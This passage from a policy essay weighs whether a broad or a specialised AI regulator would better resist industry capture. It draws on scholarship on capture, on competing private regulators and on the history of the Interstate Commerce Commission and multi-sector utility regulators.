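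AI Now also describes several limits to the comparison. The sale of a drug is a fairly clear event, but it is hard to say where the AI market begins. If a new agency covered every company that develops AI for its own use, it would have to regulate companies such as Walmart. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold based on the computation used in training, but the threshold excluded every system in operation at the time. AI Now also argues that risk depends heavily on how people use a system. Existing regulators oversee many of those uses, so a new agency would have to take over some of their work or share it with them.

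American courts now give less legal weight to an agency's expertise, too. Until 2024, they generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what such laws mean. AI Now therefore advises Congress to state an AI agency's powers explicitly. Even an agency staffed by AI specialists could lose in court if its founding law did not clearly cover a new kind of system.

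The FDA is also an awkward model for avoiding capture. AI Now cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 per cent of the agency's work, and says that the agency negotiates with industry over how to use them. The FDA's record is weaker on medicines already on sale, which is a concern for AI oversight because developers and their customers can keep changing a system after its release.

In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel makes the general case that regulators who lack expertise are easier to capture. Companies pay technical specialists more than governments do and keep much of their information secret, so regulators with too few staff come to depend on the companies. Outside advice can fill the gap but has its own problems. Only four of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI were ethicists, and proposed "red lines"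 against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens were dropped from the group's guidelines.

Von Knebel recommends competitive salaries, research budgets that let regulators commission their own assessments, and training that leaves lasting knowledge inside the agency. These would help a broad regulator as much as a narrow one, and the brief does not take a position on which is better. Its American examples of capture come mostly from agencies with a fairly narrow field, including the aviation regulator. That agency had specialised in one industry for decades, but by von Knebel's account Boeing still won the right to certify much of its own work, and this contributed to the 737 MAX crashes.

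### When the experts come from industry

One reply is that a specialised agency has to recruit experts, and many of the best-informed people in AI have worked for developers. An agency that hired 100 of them could rely less on company documents and still adopt the companies' view of which risks matter.

This is a serious problem for the claim that specialisation makes an agency independent, but it does less to defend broad agencies. Officials who know little about AI can also absorb the industry's outlook from its briefings, and they are less able to spot errors in them. A former developer who sympathises with the industry can at least recognise when a company has run its safety test on an easier version of the task.

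The reply is stronger on technical questions than on questions of values. Whether a test measures what a company says it measures is largely a technical question, and an expert who made excuses for a bad test would risk looking foolish to other experts. But how much risk the public should accept in return for faster progress is a question of values, and a shared outlook can influence the answer without anyone making a technical mistake. An agency could have specialists check the evidence while people from other backgrounds decide what level of risk is acceptable. It could also recruit from universities, although von Knebel notes that academics may have industry funding. Neither measure requires a broad mandate, but a broad regulator with enough specialists could adopt them too.

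### What would count against the argument

If the argument is right, agencies with more experts per industry should run more of their own tests, find more errors in companies' evidence and change more of what companies propose. The difference should be large in complex fields and small in simple ones. When a legislature gives an agency new industries without new staff, the agency should become more deferential to the industry it already regulated. The case for broad mandates predicts that the agency will become less deferential if the industries have opposing interests, so agencies that expanded this way can be used to test the two arguments directly.

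It would seriously weaken the argument if well-staffed specialised agencies relied on company data as heavily as thinly staffed broad ones, because specialisation would not have produced independent knowledge. The same is true if specialised agencies found the errors but still approved what the companies wanted, since their knowledge would not have reduced the industry's influence. It would also count against the argument if broad agencies with a shared technical team caught as many errors as specialised agencies of the same size. Expertise would still matter, but a government could have it without giving up a broad mandate.

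## The argument that other features of an agency matter more

Some scholars think that whether an industry gets its way depends less on the breadth of a regulator's remit, which determines the firms it deals with, than on other rules. These include who pays the regulator's staff, where they may work afterwards, and whether the regulator can make a company hand over its test results. These scholars would want such rules in any agency, broad or narrow. A more pessimistic group expects any central regulator to end up serving established interests, however carefully its founders design it.

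### Safeguards that do not depend on breadth

Lawyers usually call an American agency independent if the president cannot dismiss its heads without good reason. Barkow thinks this feature does little to stop an industry from dominating an agency. Her article, *Insulating Agencies*, identifies five "equalizing factors" that earlier legal writing on independent agencies had mostly neglected. The safeguards she discusses include an agency's funding, its personnel rules, its relations with other agencies and its power to report to the public.

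Funding matters because Congress can punish an agency through its budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats of budget cuts from the members of Congress who oversaw it, including one that followed an attempt to make company auditors more independent. An agency with its own income is harder to threaten this way, but the source of that income matters. Fees from drug companies make the Food and Drug Administration less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the industry.

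Personnel rules address the revolving door. Banning officials from taking industry jobs for some years after leaving the agency would give them less reason to go easy on the industry. But it would also put off applicants, which is a serious problem in a field with few independent experts. Existing rules may also work badly in AI. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older fields, because they don't know the industry or the jobs in it.

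Public reporting can win an agency allies. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, recount that Congress passed the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after the national press had covered the contamination at Love Canal in New York State. They also cite research showing that American mine safety regulators become more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. But this support fades with public attention, and it tends to come after people have been hurt. A regulator trying to prevent a kind of AI accident that has never happened has no such disaster to cite when seeking support.

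Moss and Carpenter list many other remedies. Agencies can set up academic advisory boards, give consumer groups a formal role, or employ "devil's advocates" to argue against the agency's own view. Courts can strike down a rule that lacks evidence, but only after the agency has made it and someone with the right to sue has done so. Moss and Carpenter also list independent expertise. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and found the health agencies more independent of the industries they oversaw. He attributed this partly to their scientific competence and partly to their alliances with a wide range of outside groups. A comparison of four agencies cannot separate those causes from the agencies' other differences, but neither cause requires a particular mandate.

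Some of these remedies can work in industry's favour. Moss and Carpenter count public notice and comment as a defence against capture because it lets campaigners and journalists follow an agency's work. Wagner's study of information capture describes how well-funded firms use the same procedure to exhaust everyone else.

One remedy on the list does rely on breadth. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews major rules from across the government, mainly by comparing their costs and benefits. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz consider it hard to capture because it is a "general institution" that does not focus on a single issue. They also want it to review decisions not to regulate, since an agency can favour an industry by doing nothing. But the office reviews rules one at a time, so an industry could still concentrate on the few that affect it.

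Bagley's more basic objection is that safeguards leave an industry's incentive to capture its regulator as strong as before. Congress would also have to enact them, and it has little reason to. Few voters care how an agency is organised, while the firms that benefit from a weak one will fight to keep it. Supporters of broad mandates can partly answer the first point, because a rule that binds many industries gives each of them less reason to pay for lobbying. They have no better answer to the second than supporters of safeguards do, because Congress also decides how broad a mandate is.

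Bagley proposes an investigative body inside the executive branch to look for capture in every federal agency. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, may hesitate to examine private groups' influence on Congress. Inspectors general have excellent access to their agencies, and the one at the Interior Department reported improper contacts between offshore drilling officials and oil companies before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. But each covers only one agency and looks mainly for fraud and waste. The new body would look only for capture, across every regulated sector, and Bagley expects this single purpose to make it dogged.

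None of this evidence shows that safeguards matter more than breadth. Showing that would require comparing broad and narrow agencies with similar funding, powers and personnel rules. Moss and Carpenter say research on preventing capture is still at an early stage, and they mostly cite studies of particular agencies.

### Two regulators instead of one

A government can also divide the oversight of an industry among several regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show mathematically how this can protect the public even when every regulator is self-interested. Each regulator has only part of the information about a firm, so each can do less for the firm by colluding with it.

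In a simplified example, a developer may have one fault in its security and another in its safety tests. It will earn $10 million if officials report neither fault, $4 million if they report one, and $2 million if they report both. A single official who has found both can ask for almost $8 million to stay silent, because silence is worth that much to the developer. To keep the official honest, the government has to make honesty worth about $8 million, through pay, promotion or the risk of punishment.

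Suppose instead that two officials each check for one fault, and neither knows what the other has found. The official who finds the security fault doesn't know how much hiding it would save the developer. It would save $6 million if it is the only fault, but only $2 million if the other official reports a second one. To be sure the developer will accept, an official can therefore ask for a bribe of no more than $2 million. The government can pay each official slightly more than that to report honestly, which costs about $4 million in total, half of what it needed with one official.

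The saving depends on officials being this cautious. Laffont and Martimort's result holds for offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, an official who had nothing to lose if the developer refused would ask for $6 million and hope there was no second fault. Keeping two such officials honest would cost $12 million, more than with a single official. The arrangement also fails if the developer can make a single deal with both officials, because the developer gains $8 million from hiding both faults.

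Actual bribes are rare in the United States, according to Moss and Carpenter, but the same reasoning applies to an unspoken promise of a job. This reasoning favours having several bodies, whether their mandates are broad or narrow. Two bodies could both specialise in AI, or one could be a laboratory that tests models and the other a consumer regulator covering the whole economy. The protection depends on both examining the same developer and neither holding all the evidence.

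Dividing regulators also has drawbacks. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares two regulators with one. With two, the firm profits less from its private information, but regulation is less efficient. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on McCarty's work on complex industries, argue that if regulators go wrong because they don't understand the industry, splitting them up leaves each with less expertise and makes them more dependent on the firms. For example, firms might find it harder to bribe two AI regulators with 50 technical staff each than one with 100, but easier to mislead them.

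### Stigler's theory of regulation as a purchase

The pessimists start from a different account of why regulation exists. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated it as something that industries buy and politicians sell. Because a government can compel people, it can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as pay subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back rival products and fix prices. In return, politicians need votes and money, which a well-organised industry can supply more easily than the scattered public.

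Stigler concluded from this that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea. Stigler also said that regulation may instead be "thrust upon" an industry, an exception that people often leave out (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

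Stigler's theory gives little reason to prefer broad agencies to narrow ones, or the reverse, because an industry gets its way by supplying politicians with what they need, and politicians control both kinds. His evidence is less discouraging for supporters of broad mandates. He found that in the 1930s American states tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many lorries and where railways were less exposed to competition from road haulage. These weight limits reflected a contest between interests, and the state legislatures that set them had broader remits than any agency.

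Critics object that Stigler generalised too far. Moss and Carpenter doubt that the fully captured regulator he described exists outside rare cases, and say that simple correlations between an industry's strength and the rules it gets are no longer good enough evidence of capture. In their volume, Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examine a famous example from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more frequencies to broadcasters. They found essentially no evidence that the existing stations had captured the commission, though scholars had blamed those stations, which stood to gain from a shortage. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

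Even if Stigler is right about an industry, the public would not necessarily be better off without a regulator. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales accept that regulation is sometimes worse than the problem it addresses but deny that it always is.

The buyers in Stigler's market for regulation don't have to be the regulated firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of property owners who use regulation to stop the building of flats or wind farms. The best-developed argument against a central AI regulator relies on this possibility.

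### Ball's proposal for competing private regulators

Dean Ball, a technology policy researcher, makes that argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He accepts that developers might capture a central AI regulator but gives more space to the danger from the professions and industries that AI threatens. The regulator would give them a single place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. They might seek a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their profession's work.

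Supporters of broad mandates see rival industries as a counterweight to developers, while Ball sees them as additional groups that could capture the regulator. Neither view is right for every rule. A requirement that a doctor check an AI system's diagnosis might protect patients, or it might only protect doctors' incomes. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, anyone who calls such a rule capture must first say what the public interest requires.

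Ball also doubts that a government agency could keep up. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and Congress often underfunds them. He notes, for example, that the bureau enforcing American export controls on AI chips lacked money and modern computer systems even though both parties supported its work.

He proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. A developer could choose to join one, which would set safety and security standards for the developer and audit it every year. In return, the developer could not be sued for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private bodies would compete on cost and methods. To discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified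 would then lose its legal protection.

*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* gives some support to this emphasis on competition. It argues that an institution's efficiency depends less on whether it is an agency, a court or a private body than on whether it is centralised and whether others can challenge it. However, Laffont and Martimort's result does not support Ball's plan, because in their model two regulators examine the same firm. Under Ball's plan, each developer would choose one body, which would hold all the evidence about that developer.

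Wei and colleagues note that private regulators can be captured in much the same way as public ones. Auditors may lack independence, and they attend the same conferences as the people they audit. The problem would be worse with only a handful of frontier developers, since losing one could ruin a private body that depended on their fees. Ball suggests several protections, including limits on the proportion of staff with industry experience and rules requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies. He also expects philanthropists to provide some of the money. The proposed self-regulatory organisations for AI would face the same risk of capture, since the industry would fund them.

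The penalty for lenient bodies may also be too severe to use. If one body certified three of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might tolerate a good deal of negligence first. The commission would also be a single public body that a few rich companies had strong reasons to influence. Ball would limit its powers, which leaves less to capture, but it would still decide who regulates the developers. His plan would also weaken a check that does not depend on any regulator, because people harmed through misuse of a model could no longer sue a certified developer in most cases. Ball replies that courts are slow, unpredictable and poorly suited to setting technical standards.

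### Influence before any agency acts

Studies of AI companies support one of the pessimists' points, that much of the industry's influence works on legislators, researchers and public opinion before any agency makes a decision. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, asking which methods of influence mattered most in AI policy at the time. Most interviewees were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each was shown a table of possible methods, and two researchers coded the transcripts separately.

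In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss and how they see it). For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or promoted their own voluntary safety policies as the starting point for law. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. One European expert thought the period before anyone drafts a law might be the most important, because it determines the draft's content.

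A regulator's remit could affect only some of the six methods that experts named most often. Wei and colleagues did not ask the experts about remits, so the last column of this table is based on the arguments for and against broad remits.

| Method of influence | Interviews naming it | Could a broad remit weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Hardly, because much of it happens before an agency has a remit |
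| Advocacy | 13 | Partly, if industries with opposing interests lobby the same agency |
| Academic capture, such as funding research that suits the industry | 10 | No |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about models | 9 | No, but legal powers to demand information could |
| Status, meaning deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 | Perhaps, if officials deal with many industries |
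| Media capture | 7 | No |

These counts show which methods experts noticed, not how well the methods worked. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list may have prompted some answers. More importantly, no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Companies had no enforcement officials to influence, so the interviews probably understate the methods that a remit could affect. Several experts expected the revolving door to become a bigger problem once regulation began. None said that companies were then trying to influence how governments organised oversight, so the interviews do not support Macey's idea that industries seek agencies of their own. But no such agency was close to being created, so companies had little to influence.

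Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead of interviews. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and built a list of 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, also drawing on earlier research. The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum because they concerned industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025.

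The mechanisms that appeared most often fell into three groups: shaping public debate and knowledge, getting around existing laws, and influencing policy directly. The most common argument for leaving companies alone, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. A broad remit would not stop a company from making that argument to the public.

The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Reporters covering a summit hear plenty of public statements and see few private meetings, so the study probably overstates the importance of public argument. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each of the 100 articles, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only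 21 and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, may not affect regulation.

Both studies suggest that no mandate, broad or narrow, would protect AI policy from most of the influence companies now have. They contain much less about what happens once a regulator has rules to enforce, which is when a broad mandate is supposed to help.

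### Where the three positions disagree about the facts

Evidence could help settle four questions that divide supporters of broad mandates, supporters of specialised agencies and those who think other features of an agency matter more.

- Does adding industries to an agency's remit dilute the influence of each? Supporters of breadth and of specialisation make opposite predictions about agencies that expanded without extra staff. The third group expects little change unless funding, legal powers or personnel rules change too.
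- Do mixed purposes cause capture? Despite Barkow's and Bagley's warnings about conflicting duties, Christopher Carrigan's study of the offshore drilling regulator suggests that voters and legislators wanted the leniency that others blamed on the industry, in which case the cause was at least partly political control.
- Does the revolving door depend on breadth? Officials who oversee many industries may care less about pleasing any one of them. But they may still specialise in one industry and go to work for it, and then pay and employment rules would matter more than the agency's remit.
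- Does breadth cost AI bodies expertise? A shared technical team might prevent the loss that supporters of specialisation expect. If salaries, budgets and access to models explain most of the difference between regulators, the third group is right.

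## Does adding industries dilute each one's influence? The Interstate Commerce Commission and utility regulators

The Interstate Commerce Commission is a natural test of the dilution argument because Congress kept adding industries to its mandate. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate the railways, added interstate trucking in 1935 and water transport in 1940, and abolished it in 1995. The railways should have had less influence over the commission after 1935 if breadth dilutes influence, or more if breadth spreads expertise too thinly. Neither prediction fits well. The railways had campaigned for the commission to regulate their competitors, and it went on to shelter established firms in both rail and trucking.

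### How the railways came to support their regulator

Farmers and merchants who shipped goods by rail were the main force behind the 1887 act. They complained of high and discriminatory rates, and the Supreme Court had just struck down the states' attempts to control those rates. According to *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952), the commission relied on these groups for political support until the First World War, while the railways and the courts opposed it. Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates in 1906. When the railways made their first general request for higher rates, in 1911, the commission refused. For several years it rejected such requests or granted only a small part of them, and it gave no substantial relief until March 1918, although wholesale prices had begun rising sharply in 1916.

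Huntington, a political scientist, argued that the commission began to favour the railways over shippers after the First World War. Shippers lost interest in the commission once it had ended the worst abuses, farmers lost political weight as the country became more urban, and the presidents of the 1920s had little enthusiasm for strict regulation. An agency needs allies to defend its budget and powers, and the commission found them in the railways. From 1924 to 1929 it held freight rates at about 165 per cent of their 1913 level, though wholesale prices had fallen to about 140 per cent of theirs. By 1932 wholesale prices had dropped by more than 30 per cent from their 1929 level, while the commission had let freight rates rise slightly. Between 1926 and the time Huntington wrote, it did not reject any request for a general rate increase outright.

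The railways defended the commission in return. In 1950 President Truman proposed giving the commission's administrative authority to a chairman whom the president would appoint. Railway witnesses and their associates dominated the hearings, and the Senate blocked the plan by 66 votes to 13. Five days later the Senate let nearly identical plans for two other commissions go ahead.

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein generalized this kind of history into a theory, the life cycle of regulatory agencies. A public campaign creates an agency, which at first regulates vigorously. The campaigners then drift away, and the agency, left alone with the industry, gradually comes to protect it. The theory doesn't depend on how many industries the agency covers, but it suggests that breadth might help, because a new industry could replace the campaigners as a counterweight. The commission,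 on Huntington's account, already depended on the railways when it acquired two new industries.

### Why the commission took on trucking and shipping

Nobody gave the commission these industries in order to weaken the railways' influence. The demand for regulating truck charges came chiefly from the railways, which were losing freight to trucks and wanted minimum charges rather than maximum ones. In 1932 the commission reported "substantially no demand" for regulating these charges to protect customers, but it still endorsed regulation that year. Representatives of the railway executives helped draft the legislation, while most truckers, the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers opposed it.

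Huntington notes that a group of long-haul trucking firms supported regulation from the start. The American Trucking Associations came to support it only late, after the commission assured it that a bureau with no connection to the railway staff would enforce the new law. The commission later broke this promise.

The fight over regulating water transport was similar. The commission and the railways wanted regulation, but farm organisations, shippers and most barge lines delayed it until 1940. One or two large private carriers and the government's own barge line had supported an earlier bill, but only if the commission was first thoroughly reorganised.

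The railways then urged Congress to also give the commission control of airline regulation and the power to charge tolls on inland waterways. In 1950 their trade association proposed moving all federal transport work into the commission, including the bureau responsible for public roads.

This history fits poorly with Macey's theory that industries seek narrow agencies of their own. The railways already had one and campaigned to broaden it. An industry with a friendly regulator can gain by bringing its competitors under the same regulator, so a wider remit may result from the industry's influence rather than limit it. The truckers seem to have feared that the railways would gain in this way, which would explain why they wanted a separate bureau.

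### How licences and collective rates worked

From 1935 a trucking firm that carried other people's goods between states generally needed a licence from the commission. Firms already in business could claim one based on their past operations. A newcomer had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required the new service, and existing carriers, including railways, could object. Licences usually limited the goods a firm could carry and the places it could serve. Someone who wanted to haul furniture from Chicago to Denver, for example, had to convince the commission that the carriers already on the route were not meeting the need.

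Carriers also set prices together through associations known as rate bureaus, then filed the rates with the commission, which could itself set minimum rates. American antitrust law normally forbids competitors to fix prices, and between 1935 and 1948 the Justice Department brought eleven major antitrust cases against carriers that the commission regulated. By Huntington's count, only one relied on information from the commission, which had long shared the railways' view that collective rate-setting was legal and desirable. In 1948 Congress allowed the commission to exempt rate bureaus from antitrust law.

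These rules protected firms that already had licences. Railways faced fewer cut-price truckers, and licensed truckers faced fewer new competitors, while customers had less choice and less chance of a low price.

Two later changes suggest that customers had been paying more as a result. Congress had exempted trucks carrying farm produce from most of the rules, and when the exemption came to include poultry in the 1950s, trucking rates for poultry fell. The economist Nancy Rose found that unionised drivers lost much of their pay advantage over other drivers after Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980, which suggests that they had been sharing the profits from restricted competition. Neither change shows whose influence had kept the restrictions in place.

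### Was the commission captured?

According to the life-cycle theory, the railways took over an agency that others had created to control them. Stigler's view implies that the railways wanted the agency from the start. In 1965 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that many railway leaders did want federal regulation, because they could not end their price wars by themselves. Weingast (1978) points out in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* that both accounts predict an agency that ends up serving the industry. Stigler's evidence on the commission fits either account, because it came from the 1920s and 1930s, when the commission was protecting railways from trucks. Telling them apart requires tracking who benefited over the agency's whole life. The commission's refusals to raise rates before 1918 fit the life-cycle theory better.

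Weingast also disputes the life-cycle theory's assumption that decline is permanent. In his model, politicians respond to whichever groups still vote on an issue, so a captured agency can recover if the public takes an interest again. He tested this on the budgets of regulators in five other fields and found tentative support in four. On this view, an added industry would act as a check only if it rewarded politicians for restraining the first one.

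The 1887 act looks like a bargain among several interests. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, attribute the distribution of its benefits to how Congress works. Members of the relevant committees could veto proposals, and the bill needed a majority in both chambers, where the interest groups had different strengths. A group with support in only one committee or chamber could therefore still demand a share of the benefits.

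Their main example is a rule that stopped railways from charging isolated shippers, mostly farmers, more than they charged shippers between cities for similar goods. Suppose a railway charges $10 a ton between two cities, where other lines compete for the traffic, and $15 a ton from a farm town that no other line serves. Under the rule, it must cut the farm rate, raise the city rate, or do both. If it were the only railway to raise its city rate, it would lose traffic to its competitors. But the competitors also serve isolated farm towns and face the same choice, so they may all settle on $12 for both routes. Farmers then save $3 a ton, city shippers pay $2 more, and the railways earn more overall if they carry enough traffic between cities.

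*The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1990), by the same three economists, tested who gained by looking for changes in share prices, as the act neared passage, that the general movement of the market could not explain. The changes for railways and for firms that shipped goods fitted what the economists had predicted from the rule. The commission's early interpretations of the rule then reduced some of the railways' unusual returns. Gilligan and colleagues say this does not fit the idea that the rule was an important tool of early regulation, and they conclude that several interests shaped the act.

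This is good evidence against the view that the railways controlled the commission from the beginning. But share prices reflect what investors expected, so they don't show how the farmers who had campaigned for the act expected to fare. Investors' reactions in 1887 also can't show who controlled the commission in 1935.

Charles Morgan, a senior research analyst at the commission, was Huntington's main critic on the later period. Morgan pointed out that the railways had often lost. They complained that the commission favoured truckers when it granted operating rights, and they tried to change this through legislation. The commission would not let them offer special rates for whole trainloads, and it cut the capital of bankrupt railways more severely than they wanted. Morgan also rejected the assumption that every rate increase favoured the railways at shippers' expense, since shippers needed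 railways that could afford to run an adequate service.

In *The ICC Re-Examined*, a 1953 exchange with his critics, Huntington replied that a few quarrels did not outweigh years of mutual support. He added that he had described whom the commission favoured and had not said that its decisions were wrong. He conceded a lot with that second reply, because it leaves Carpenter and Moss's test without a standard for the public interest.

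The figures on freight rates do not provide the missing standard either. Wholesale prices are a poor guide to a railway's costs, because a railway has to maintain its track even when a depression has cut much of its traffic. Congress had also told the commission in 1920 to set rates that would earn the railways as a whole a fair return. Some of the generosity that Huntington describes may therefore have been required by that law.

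The extension to trucking comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The commission itself had reported that customers were not asking for protection, the railways sought the law and helped to write it, and the commission then used it to limit competition. But Congress passed the law during the Depression, when many people thought unrestrained competition was ruining industry, and it might have acted with less prompting. "Probable" capture seems a fair description. This capture did not require corruption. Huntington thought the commission's general policies had benefited one interest group, but that its decisions in particular cases had never caused anything like a scandal.

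### What the new industries changed

Huntington's indexes allow a rough comparison of freight rates before and after the commission gained authority over trucking and shipping. In each column, 1913 equals 100.

| Period | Freight rates | Wholesale prices | Freight rates compared with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1929 | about 165 | about 140 | 18 per cent higher |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 | 15 per cent higher |
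| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 | 4 per cent higher |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 | 1 per cent lower |

The gap narrowed after the remit grew, as we would expect if adding industries diluted each one's influence. But most of the narrowing came after 1945, when the end of wartime price controls made wholesale prices rise faster than any regulator was likely to raise rates. Huntington was more struck by how hard the commission tried to keep up. It approved ten general increases in freight rates between June 1946 and September 1951, whereas it had resisted increases for about two years during the inflation of the First World War. The comparison can't separate the effect of a wider remit from that of inflation.

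The industries' interests are a better guide to whether influence is diluted. Railways and truckers fought over who would carry a given load and how low truckers' prices could go. But once truckers had licences, both industries gained from keeping newcomers out and from being allowed to set prices together. The dilution argument gives little reason to expect protection from capture on questions where the industries want the same thing.

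The farmers and manufacturers who paid for transport wanted the opposite, but the commission did not regulate them. The 1935 act brought more sellers under the commission, whereas in Peltzman's model a counterweight would have had to come from buyers. Buyers did have an outside advocate in the Department of Agriculture, which regularly appeared before the commission to oppose higher freight rates. In 1948 the department asked the commission to investigate whether bad management was the real reason the railways needed more money, and the commission declined. The department could make its case, but the commission did not depend on it for support as it did on the railways.

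Licensing also worked one application at a time. The carriers already on a route had a lot to lose from a new competitor, and hardly anyone else would have noticed the case. A broader mandate could do little to prevent capture in such cases, as with the Consumer Product Safety Commission's product standards.

A defender of broad mandates could reasonably object that the commission never had one, because trains, trucks and barges compete in what is largely a single market for moving freight. In 1981, Weingast classed the commission with the airline and broadcasting regulators as industry-specific, in contrast to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. The case is therefore not conclusive evidence of how an agency with a truly wide remit would behave.

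But defenders could use this objection to dismiss any counterexample if they call a mandate broad only when its industries turn out to restrain each other. They need a rule they can apply in advance. They could ask whether the industries sell to each other, as electricity companies do to aluminium smelters, or sell similar things to the same customers. Anyone applying this rule in 1935 would have expected little protection, because railways and truckers mostly sold the same service to the same people.

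The commission's history therefore refutes the simple claim that each added industry reduces the influence of the others, but it hardly tested the narrower claim that this happens when the industries have opposing interests. For AI, the effect would depend on which industries were regulated alongside the developers. A regulator that covered frontier developers, cloud computing companies and social media companies might resemble the commission after 1935, because these firms compete in some markets but could all gain from licences that kept out newcomers. Adding the hospitals and banks that buy AI systems would be more like putting shippers under the commission's authority.

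The case is less useful for testing whether a broader mandate reduces expertise. That would require knowing how many people worked on railways before and after 1935, but Huntington's staff figures start in 1947. They show a slight fall, from about 2,280 employees that year to 2,160 in 1950.

Huntington wanted to replace the commission with three narrower ones under a broader authority, all inside the Department of Commerce. The secretary would issue general policy directions but could not decide individual cases or dismiss commissioners. C. Dickerman Williams, who had been the department's chief lawyer, doubted that this would reduce the railways' influence, because the department was close to business and would come to sympathise with the railways too. Williams cited a 1953 newspaper report that the Secretary of Commerce supported a bill to speed up decisions on railway rate increases, while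 the supposedly captured commission opposed it.

### Regulators of several utilities

Regulators that oversee several utilities, such as electricity, water and telecommunications, offer a somewhat better test because their industries compete with one another less directly than railways and truckers did. Germany's Federal Network Agency is one such regulator, and it has also become an AI authority.

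Many developing countries considered this model in the 1990s as they privatised state utilities. Warrick Smith of the World Bank was an early advocate. *Single-Sector Versus Multi-Sector Regulatory Framework*, a consultants' review of the arguments, reports that Smith expected such a regulator to be harder for politicians to control because it would not answer to any one ministry. It could also share economists and other specialists across industries, which mattered because they were scarce in many of these countries.

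The same review reproduces a list of the advantages and drawbacks of multi-sector regulators, which Schwartz and Satola drew up for the World Bank in 2000. Industry capture appears under both. A regulator with several sectors may be harder for any one of them to dominate, but a dominant company might capture the whole body instead of a single sector's regulator. Something similar seems to have happened when the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated railways, took over trucking.

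Schwartz and Satola also explain how breadth might protect a regulator from politicians. If a minister pressed the regulator to hold down water prices to win votes, electricity and telephone companies would object too, because the decision could set a precedent for them. This mechanism is plausible, but it protects against political control, not capture. The companies would have no reason to object to a precedent that was too generous to the water company, since they all sell to the public and would like higher prices. Their interests are aligned on prices, much as those of railways and truckers were on entry.

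Evidence on how these regulators perform is thin. The consultants drew on a 2008 study of five West African countries, with case studies of regulators covering electricity, water and telecommunications in Cape Verde, The Gambia and Niger. They describe the research as mixed on whether the model makes regulation more efficient and effective. They did not measure capture, but in their judgement it often depends on the legal framework and political realities, and only adequate safeguards can limit it. This is close to the view that other features matter more than breadth.

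A companion paper, *Are MSRAs a Good Model to use in Developing Countries?*, says it is too early to assess the model. It warns that an agency with few staff may build specialist knowledge more slowly and delay decisions if it has to work on several complex sectors at once. That supports the case for specialised agencies, although a small country may then end up with several regulators that each have even fewer staff. The paper also found that working in one sector does not always teach staff about another, which weakens the argument for sharing specialists.

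Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because governments do not choose a regulator's remit at random. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, explain that American states, being smaller, gave each newly regulated industry to their existing utility commissions, while the federal government was large enough to set up separate agencies. Small countries have the same reason to combine regulators, and many are also short of money and trained staff. If their regulators gave in to companies more often, the cause might be those shortages rather than the breadth of their remits. Aubert and Laffont add that local firms had asked for the first state commissions. Some firms wanted protection from extortion by local politicians, and others from powerful customers or suppliers. A broad regulator can therefore begin with a request from industry, as Stigler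 would expect.

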